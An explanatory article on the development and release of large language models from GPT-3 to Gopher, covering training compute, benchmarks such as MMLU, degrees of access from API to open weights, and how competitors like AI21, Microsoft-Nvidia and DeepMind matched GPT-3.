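# Large language models from GPT-3 to Llama 2: who built them, who could use them, and how fast the capability spread

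## Text models, training compute and degrees of access

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it as ten times larger than any comparable earlier model. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and gave outsiders access through a waiting list. By July 2023 many other organisations had trained models of similar ability, and anyone could download some of them.

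### How a text model works

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so English text has more tokens than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on a web collection of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model's computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters, or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, which is 175 billion for GPT-3. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token,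 while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

The parameters start out as random numbers, and training gives them useful values. The training software runs real text through the model, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The quantity it drives down is the loss, averaged over all T tokens:

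L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when a model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of one in a hundred. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on as much of the web as they can collect and clean. This method is called self-supervision, and the long first round of training that uses it is called pretraining.

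Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the idea also covers images and other data, and "general-purpose model" because it hides how unfinished these systems are before adaptation. They warned that any flaw in a foundation model passes to everything built on it.

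The term "text-to-text" became familiar through T5, a Google model designed to handle every language task by taking in text and producing text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the input "translate English to German: That is good." and the output "Das ist gut." T5 has one part for reading the input and another for writing the output. GPT-3 and its successors have a different architecture, but they are also text-to-text models in the plain sense that text goes in and text comes out.

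### Few-shot prompting and instruction tuning

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Few-shot prompting instead puts a few worked examples in the model's input, followed by the case to solve, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Brown and colleagues generally used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's input window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also answered without reference texts, but GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading and inference tests.

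If text alone can specify the task, a customer can use a model for almost anything by sending it text, without having a copy of it.

GPT-3 as first released was a base model, a model trained only to predict the next token. A base model given a question may answer it, or may produce four more questions, since web pages contain lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training in answering requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made one from GPT-3 in three steps:

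1. Contractors wrote model answers to requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts of this kind.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The team adjusted the first model by reinforcement learning, so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

People who compared the outputs preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized original. The judges were about 40 contractors and a few others, the requests came from OpenAI's own customers, and tuning lowered scores on some standard language tests unless the team mixed pretraining text back in. Still, the result makes parameter counts a poor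 guide to a model's usefulness, and comparisons between one developer's base model and another's instruction-tuned model nearly useless.

### What training costs in arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training. For a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens there is a simple estimate, which Kaplan and colleagues derived by counting. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the backward pass, takes about twice as many again, or 4N. Over the whole training text this gives

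C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues used GPT-3's unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion and calculated that training took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day. Such a machine would need about ten years to train GPT-3.

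The formula ignores the attention operation, in which the model relates tokens to one another, but Brown and colleagues put this at usually under 10% of the total compute. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, from the parameter count, while the later Chinchilla study included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this discrepancy. At GPT-3's size, the choice changes the result by less than 1%. For T5, the formula's factor is 3 instead of 6, because only half the model's parameters process any given token. Its largest version, with 11 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's total.

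C ≈ 6ND estimates how much compute a developer used to train a model, but not how well the developer used it. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, takes the same compute, and the formula doesn't show which of the two would be better. Research on scaling laws addresses that question, and the accepted answer changed in 2022.

### MMLU, the period's usual yardstick

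To compare abilities, developers most often quoted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), a few months after GPT-3 appeared. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them by hand from free sources such as practice exams. One mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the choices are 75, 76 (correct), 22 and 23. The tester puts up to five solved questions from the same subject into the prompt, followed by the new question. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability.

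Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored 26.0%, no better than chance. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using real exam results where they had them and educated guesses where they did not.

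A model's average MMLU score also hides large differences between subjects. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, averaged 48.9% and beat GPT-3, a model sixteen times its size. MMLU scores are therefore a rough guide to whether one model had caught up with another, and a better one when both had the same kind of training. The test is now too easy to separate the strongest models, but it is the most widely shared measure for 2020 to 2023.

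### From unreleased to fully open

Developers have many options between keeping a model secret and publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options in six steps, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022, and places each system by how its developer first released it.

| Step | Example | What an outsider can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
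|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Gopher (DeepMind) | Read what the developer publishes about it | There is no outside access to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Whatever the current stage permits | The developer can delay later stages, but cannot recall files already out |
| Hosted | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Query it through a web page or app | Yes |
| API | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Query it from other software; fine-tune it if the developer offers that; no view of the parameters and no copy | Yes |
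| Downloadable | OPT (Meta) | Query, fine-tune, inspect and copy it | No |
| Fully open | BLOOM (BigScience) | All of that, and also study the training data and rerun the training | No |

An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's text goes to the developer's machines and the answer comes back, so the developer can log requests, limit their number and block a user. The developer can also retire the model. In a notice on the general availability of its GPT-4 API, OpenAI set 4 January 2024 as the end date for the original GPT-3 models. From then on, programs that requested them by their standard names would get answers from a replacement. OpenAI still retires models, and its deprecation schedule for developers lists 1 April 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-5.1. Such retirements are a serious drawback for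 researchers who want to repeat old experiments.

A model has "open weights" if anyone may download its parameters, whatever the licence. Anyone who has the file can run the model unobserved, retrain it, share it, and remove safety features such as content filters. The developer can take down its download page or sue over the licence, but neither deletes existing copies. *Beyond the Binary (2026)*, a policy report on open-weight models, concludes that they "cannot be contained" once released.

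As a middle course, some developers gated their weights, sending the files only to applicants they had approved. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. It works best where the developer still runs the model and can shut a user out. Gating a downloadable model works only as long as every approved applicant keeps the files private, and Solaiman doubted that researchers who share things within the same circles would do so. Weights can also leak before a planned release, as those of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its hosted release.

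A "fully open" model comes with its training code and training data as well as its weights, so the term is stricter than "open weights". Many people call any downloadable model "open source", a habit that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) tries to correct by explaining that an open-weight model may or may not be open source. An OECD article on risk and transparency in open-weight models also mentions developers who publish the code for running a model but withhold its weights.

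Even people allowed to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size fills 350 gigabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a later open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors, even with its parameters stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, these come to $200,000 before the cost of servers and electricity. Renting the machines is cheaper at first, and small models can run on a laptop, but many people who are free to download the largest models will pay someone else to run them.

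### Getting a model and making one

Diffusion is the spread of models, or of the means to make them, from one actor to others. A company with a fast connection can get a 350-gigabyte model within a day, by download or from a leak, but that brings it no closer to training one itself. Training one would require about 10²³ computing operations, hundreds of billions of tokens of cleaned text, and engineers who can keep a large training run from failing. API access provides even less, since the customer receives only the model's outputs.

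A group that cannot afford pretraining can download another developer's base model and tune it to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues used 13,000 demonstration prompts in their first step, which suggests that such tuning may take little data. The resulting model is new, but it still depends on another developer having released the base.

Knowledge of how to build a model can also spread when its developer withholds the weights. Solaiman distinguishes access to a model from the components that help others replicate it, such as a technical paper, training code and configuration settings. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper giving the model's size, the amount of training text and many of the training settings. A competitor could estimate from the paper how much computing a replica would need.

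## GPT-3 and the terms on which OpenAI released it (2020)

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 and opened the model to selected customers two weeks later. For the next few years, other developers compared their models with GPT-3, partly because of its results and partly because the paper reported scores on dozens of tests at eight model sizes, along with the computing used to train each model.

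### Eight models of one design

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to every token's internal representation, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Brown and colleagues took their design from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Their only change was to limit attention to nearby tokens in alternate layers, which saves computing.

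They trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Following the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, they made the models much larger for the amount of text than was usual. The largest has 96 layers, represents each token by 12,288 numbers, and can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Its parameter count follows almost entirely from the first two figures. With a width of d numbers per token, the attention step has about 4d² parameters. The feed-forward step expands each representation to four times its width and shrinks it again, which takes another 8d²:

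12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion

The table that turns 50,257 tokens into numbers adds 0.6 billion parameters, for a total of about 174.6 billion. A reader of the paper could therefore work out the shape of the network, but not the values of its parameters.

### The training text

The text came from five collections:

| Collection | Share of training text | Passes through it | Tokens available |
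|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered (web pages) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The WebText2 row is also slightly inconsistent, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes through that collection. Brown and colleagues deliberately gave the collections they thought were better a larger share than their size warranted, and accepted that some text would be repeated.

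Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, needed the most cleaning. The team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes. They trained a simple classifier to tell raw web pages from WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to score every page from 0 to 1. They then kept a page only if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9, exceeded 1 minus its score. This works out to

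probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a perfect score was always kept. A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one scoring 0.5 had under 3%, and one scoring 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, so a small amount of unusual text remained. The team also removed near-duplicates. About 93% of the words in the final mixture were English.

### One model against the specialists

Before GPT-3, the best score on a language test usually belonged to a model fine-tuned for that test. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned for any of its tests. On LAMBADA, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given worked examples, compared with the previous record of 68.0%. Its best score on TriviaQA was almost 11 points higher than that of the strongest fine-tuned T5.

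GPT-3's results were less impressive on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight tests of language understanding. With 32 examples per test, it averaged 71.8, slightly above the 69.0 that BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model from 2018, reached after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0, and GPT-3 was well behind the newest fine-tuned systems on most of the tests.

GPT-3 did very badly on one of the eight tests, WiC, in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while the fine-tuned record was 76.1%. Brown and colleagues could not find a phrasing of the question that helped. GPT-3 was also weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team suspected that a model that processes text only from left to right is at a disadvantage when comparing two passages.

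The eight sizes made it possible to see what scale contributed:

| Parameters | Layers | SuperGLUE average | Two-digit addition | Readers' accuracy in spotting its news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 50.2 | 2.0% | 76% |
| 350 million | 24 | 56.2 | 4.1% | 61% |
| 760 million | 24 | 56.8 | 3.5% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 60.0 | 4.5% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 64.3 | 8.9% | 62% |
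| 6.7 billion | 32 | 63.6 | 11.9% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 40 | 66.9 | 55.5% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 96 | 73.2 | 100% | 52% |

The SuperGLUE and addition scores are few-shot results. The SuperGLUE column uses the development questions, so its last figure differs from the official 71.8. SuperGLUE scores rise with model size at every step but one, and Brown and colleagues found similarly smooth gains on most tasks. On addition, however, the models showed almost no ability up to 6.7 billion parameters, after which scores climbed steeply. A developer who had stopped at 6.7 billion would have had little reason to expect a perfect score from a larger model of the same design.

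For the last column, about 80 Americans per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or the model wrote each one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Readers again scored only 52% against the largest model when the articles were about 500 words long. GPT-3 still tended to repeat or contradict itself over longer passages.

One doubt about these scores is that the training text, which came from the web, might have contained the test questions. The team had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they re-scored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. Most results barely changed. LAMBADA fell from 86.4% to 86.0%, and TriviaQA rose from 71.2% to 71.3%. Overlap may have inflated the scores on two other tests, which Brown and colleagues marked with an asterisk.

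It was also unclear whether the examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a new task or only help it recognise one from its training. Some evidence suggests that it learns new tasks. When the team asked it to restore words with stray symbols between the letters, an exercise unlikely to appear on the web, it got 8% right with only an instruction and 67% with 100 examples. The team also searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems, each written in two forms, and found only 17 of them. But GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, and the team left the general question open.

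### What OpenAI published and what it kept

A team that wanted to build its own GPT-3 could find these things in the paper:

- the number of layers, the width and the other dimensions of all eight models
- the training settings, such as the learning rate and the 3.2 million tokens that the largest model processed between updates
- the sources of the text, their shares and the filtering method
- the total training compute and the type of processor, Nvidia's V100

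OpenAI published unfiltered samples of GPT-3's writing, the arithmetic and word-puzzle tests, statistics on the languages in the training data, and a short description of the model and its limits in a public code repository. It did not release the weights, the training code or the dataset.

The missing code mattered because a model of this size does not fit on one processor. Brown and colleagues mention that they split it both within and between layers, but a competitor had to write and debug the software to do this. The paper also describes Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", so a rival could not reassemble the exact training mixture, though it could still build a model very similar to GPT-3.

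### The earlier experiment with GPT-2

OpenAI had withheld the same three things in February 2019, when it announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited the danger that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

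In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2, putting out larger versions at intervals and studying the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of its earlier stance on withholding the model. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. That month outsiders released a replica, OpenGPT-2, and estimated its cloud computing cost at about $50,000.

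When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI conceded that motivated people could replicate language models without any release. The staged release had delayed public access to the full model by nine months, and it is hard to tell from the absence of observed misuse whether the delay prevented any harm.

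### Access by application

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gradually gave more people access to it through an API. The API opened on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for invited or approved users. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported that it was the company's first commercial product. It was free for the first two months, according to VentureBeat, and companies such as Reddit and the study-app maker Quizlet had tried it before the launch.

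Customers could use the models as they were or have one trained further on their own examples. They had to pass a review before releasing an application to the public. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how freely users could generate text. The company considered open-ended applications especially prone to misuse, and favoured designs with content filters, limits on length or a person checking the output. It could cut off customers whose applications caused harm.

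In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Sales would help pay for research. Few organisations could run models this large, so a hosted service would reach smaller businesses. And if someone found a harmful use, OpenAI could restrict access, which it could not do with a published model.

The second reason explains why OpenAI offered a service, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have released them as well. Hardware was a real obstacle for small users, even though Brown and colleagues estimated that the electricity to generate 100 pages cost only a few cents. The case for keeping the weights private therefore rests on revenue and control, and either would have been enough. The misuse that control could prevent was still mostly a future risk. OpenAI's researchers had monitored forums where people discuss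 disinformation and fraud, and after the initial interest in GPT-2 they had found few experiments with language models and no successful uses. They judged that the threat from such groups was not immediate but could grow as models became more reliable.

The restrictions also kept out people who wanted to study the model. OpenAI ran a separate programme for academics, but by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. The programme gave priority to research on fairness and on how the models represent different groups.

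### Microsoft's licence and the end of the waiting list

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. It had invested in OpenAI the year before, and GPT-3 had been trained on processors in its cluster. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that the deal would expand the company's cloud platform in a way that "democratizes AI technology", VentureBeat reported.

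The word "exclusively" is easy to misread. OpenAI (2020) did not use it in its own post that day, and said the licence was for Microsoft's "own products and services" and would not affect API customers. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out the same tension. The exclusivity applied to the underlying model, which Microsoft could build directly into its products, while everyone else had only the API. The deal changed little in practice for competitors, since OpenAI had not been offering the weights to anyone else, but a company with enough money could no longer expect to buy the same rights.

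By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI figures cited by VentureBeat. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, some 17 months after the launch, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. It banned spam, malware, adult content and political campaigning, among other uses, and continued to review applications before they went live. It still did not offer the weights for download.

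## The first companies to match GPT-3 (2021)

By November 2021, when OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3, an Israeli start-up had been offering a model of the same size to all comers for three months. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced one with three times as many parameters. Google's DeepMind laboratory in London had trained a model that beat GPT-3 on most tests, but outsiders did not learn of it until December. All three are dense models for English text, and their designs are close to GPT-3's:

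| Model | Announced | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | August 2021 | 178 billion | 76 | 13,824 | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 530 billion | 105 | 20,480 | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 80 | 16,384 | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

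The compute figures for the three newer models are estimates from C ≈ 6ND.

### Jurassic-1: GPT-3's recipe in a different shape

Yoav Shoham of Stanford University, the entrepreneur Ori Goshen, and Amnon Shashua, head of the car-technology company Mobileye, founded AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv in 2017. The company had about 40 employees and had raised $34.5 million when it launched Jurassic-1, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. AI21, which did not own a supercomputer, trained the model on a public cloud service, using more than 800 processors over many months.

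*Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), AI21's technical paper, shows how much the company took from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. AI21 trained on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had, and tried in part to reproduce OpenAI's mixture of sources. It also used the learning rate and batch size that OpenAI had published for a model of this size. OpenAI had not released the software for splitting a model over many processors, but by 2021 Microsoft had published DeepSpeed and Nvidia had published Megatron-LM for this purpose, and AI21 built on both.

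The main change was to the shape of the network. A 2020 theory by Levine and colleagues held that extra layers only pay off if each layer is wide enough, so that every parameter budget has a best depth. For 175 billion parameters the theory put it at about 80 layers, well short of GPT-3's 96. AI21 settled on 76 because the hardware imposed limits of its own. For example, the layers had to divide into groups with equal amounts of work. With the formula that gave 173.9 billion parameters for GPT-3's layers, Jurassic-1's come to

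12 × 76 × 13,824² ≈ 174.3 billion

AI21 had therefore arranged almost exactly the same number of parameters in fewer, wider layers. The press called its model "larger" because it has 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 in total, but nearly all of the extra parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers.

A wide network is faster than a deep one because a processor can do many operations within a layer at once but must compute the layers in order. On the same hardware, AI21's design generated text up to 23% faster than GPT-3's, though each training step was only 1.5% faster. Lieber and colleagues did not report training a 96-layer model on the same text, so their paper is better evidence for the gain in speed than for any in accuracy.

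The larger table comes from a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, five times GPT-3's. Unlike GPT-3, Jurassic-1 has single tokens for whole phrases and names, such as "Higgs boson" and "National Public Radio". VentureBeat gave the example "Once in a while I like to visit New York City", which takes 11 tokens in GPT-3 and 4 in Jurassic-1. That sentence is an extreme case. Over a range of English texts, Lieber and colleagues counted 0.227 tokens per byte for GPT-3 and 0.163 for Jurassic-1, a reduction of 28%.

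The work of processing a text grows with the number of tokens, so shorter sequences are cheaper and faster to process. An input window of 2,048 tokens also holds 39% more text, which leaves room for more examples in a prompt. The drawback is that the token table takes up 3.6 billion parameters, or 2% of the model. Because developers divide text into tokens differently, the same token count can represent different amounts of text. Jurassic-1's 300 billion training tokens probably contained a good deal more writing than GPT-3's 300 billion.

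AI21 compared the models by testing GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which let it check whether it had caught up without having a copy of GPT-3. Both models averaged 66.7% on ten tests without worked examples. GPT-3 was 2.4 points ahead on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Jurassic-1 was 5.4 points ahead on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a test of only 277 questions. Small differences mean little here, because changing just the labels or line breaks around a question moved Jurassic-1's score on one science test by as much as two points.

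AI21 also claimed two advantages, with weaker evidence. Jurassic-1 predicted text better than GPT-3 in 16 of 19 collections, but at least two of those, Stack Exchange and OpenSubtitles, were also sources of its training text. The claim that it could do better with many examples in the prompt rested on two classification tests of the small, 7.5-billion-parameter version. In an outside trial reported in VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist?* (2021), the software developer Abhishek Iyer put 157 trivia questions to Jurassic-1, which answered 55% correctly, against 73% for GPT-3. The true gap was probably smaller, because GPT-3 was tested using a prompt with examples that OpenAI supplied, and no such prompt existed yet for Jurassic-1. Jurassic-1 can fairly be described as about as good as GPT-3, as Connor Leahy of the research group EleutherAI expected at its launch. He told VentureBeat that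 the model was an impressive feat of engineering but not fundamentally new.

AI21's terms of access differed from OpenAI's. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* invited anyone to sign up and start using the API immediately. Goshen later said AI21 was the first company to offer a large language model without a waiting list. Users got 10,000 free tokens a day from the large model, enough to try it but too few for systematic tests. They could also train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples, though AI21 reviewed each request for this by hand.

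In other respects AI21 was no more open than OpenAI. It did not release the weights or source code, and it declined to tell VentureBeat what it had done to reduce bias. Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher with early access, used preset scenarios to get the model to produce antisemitic text, and called the model "fragile".

### Megatron-Turing NLG: one model on thousands of processors

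Microsoft and Nvidia announced the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 11 October 2021. It is of interest today mainly because its developers published a detailed account of how to train a model far too big for any one processor, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022).

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. For each parameter, the system stores the value itself at two levels of precision (6 bytes), the adjustment that the latest text calls for, also at two levels (6 bytes), and two running averages of past adjustments (8 bytes):

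530 × 10⁹ × 20 bytes = 10.6 terabytes

Nvidia's A100, the processor they used, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing these numbers alone takes at least 133 A100s. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the calculation. Each training step used a batch of 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and processing the whole batch at once would have required another 16.9 terabytes. Processing the sequences one at a time and adding up the adjustments cuts that to 8.8 gigabytes.

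Smith and colleagues divided the work in three ways at once. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits every layer across the eight processors in a server. Each processor holds an eighth of the layer's parameters and computes part of its result, and then the eight combine their parts. Because they have to do this in every layer, they need very fast connections, so tensor parallelism stays inside one server.

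Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different servers. The model's 105 layers made 35 stages of three layers each. A server finishes its three layers, hands the result to the next server and starts on the next piece of the batch, as on an assembly line. Little data has to travel between servers, but some of them stand idle while the line fills up at the start of each batch and empties at the end. With m pieces and p stages, the share of the ideal speed that remains is

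m / (m + p − 1)

One complete copy of the model takes 280 processors, eight in each of 35 stages. Data parallelism adds more copies. Each copy processes a different part of the batch, and at the end of the step the copies combine their adjustments so that they stay identical. This is the simplest way to use more hardware, but the copies have to share a batch of limited size, because too large a batch produces a worse model.

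Smith and colleagues timed the system at three sizes on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer with 560 servers:

| Servers | Processors | Copies of the model | Seconds per step | TeraFLOP/s per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 |

An A100 can do at most 312 teraFLOP/s, so the processors ran at 36% to 40% of their peak. Using 50% more processors made the system only 35% faster. The pipeline formula accounts for part of the loss. If each sequence is a separate piece, eight copies of the model get 240 pieces each and reach 88% of the ideal speed, while twelve copies get 160 each and reach 82%. At 44.4 seconds per step, training on 270 billion tokens would take about 35 days, not counting interruptions and the smaller batches at the start.

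Microsoft and Nvidia explained their method and published the software, which made one part of the job easier for everyone. Most of the training text came from The Pile, a public collection of text datasets, and from two public snapshots of Common Crawl, which the team filtered much as OpenAI had done. But other developers could not get the use of several thousand A100s for a month or more. Training at this scale was also sensitive to the settings chosen. Higher learning rates made the model less stable, and it failed to learn at all when its starting values were spread too widely.

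Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, but its gains were modest. With examples in the prompt, it scored 87.2% on LAMBADA, the last-word test, against GPT-3's 86.4%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday situation, it scored 82.4% against 79.3%. The largest improvement among the reading tests was on yes-or-no questions, from 77.5% to 84.8%. In Microsoft's announcement, also titled *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2021), the companies interpreted the small amount of training text as a sign that larger models learn faster. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla the next year suggested instead that such a large model needed far more text.

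Microsoft and Nvidia announced the model without offering a download or a public API. Smith and colleagues had taken no measures against bias, and they wrote that nobody should deploy the model without them. When they tested it on unfinished sentences about 323 occupations, it gave a male word a higher probability than a female one for 78% of the occupations.

### Gopher: a year between training and publication

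DeepMind described its 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021, in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). But in the model card, a summary of the model's intended uses and limitations, DeepMind dated Gopher to December 2020. Other details in the paper fit the earlier date. DeepMind finished collecting the web text in November 2020, and Rae and colleagues wrote that The Pile, dated 2020, did not yet exist when they trained Gopher.

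DeepMind therefore had a stronger model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI's paper. Anyone who relied on announcements would have believed that GPT-3 had no equal in English until AI21's launch in August 2021. In September 2021, for example, contestants on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher scored 60.0%. Rae and colleagues did not say when they ran the test, but Gopher was already nine months old when the contestants made their predictions.

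Gopher's training text, MassiveText, is a collection of 10.5 terabytes:

| Part | Share of training text | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 48% | 506 billion |
| Books | 27% | 560 billion |
| C4 (web pages that Google collected for T5) | 10% | 182 billion |
| News | 10% | 676 billion |
| GitHub (program code) | 3% | 422 billion |
| Wikipedia | 2% | 4 billion |

The parts add up to 2.35 trillion tokens, and Gopher was trained on 300 billion of them. DeepMind chose each part's share of the training data by training models on seven different mixtures and comparing how well they predicted other texts. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training data, compared with 16% of GPT-3's.

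DeepMind avoided OpenAI's method of filtering web pages with a classifier, because it might remove dialects and styles that are rare in the texts the classifier favours. For MassiveWeb it used simple rules instead:

- a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 letters
- it must contain at least two of eight very common words, such as "the" and "with"
- no more than 90% of its lines may start with a bullet point
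- it must not repeat too many of its own lines, paragraphs or phrases

DeepMind then removed near-duplicate pages. To test whether these steps helped, it trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the text left after each stage. The simple rules improved the models dramatically, and removing duplicates improved them further.

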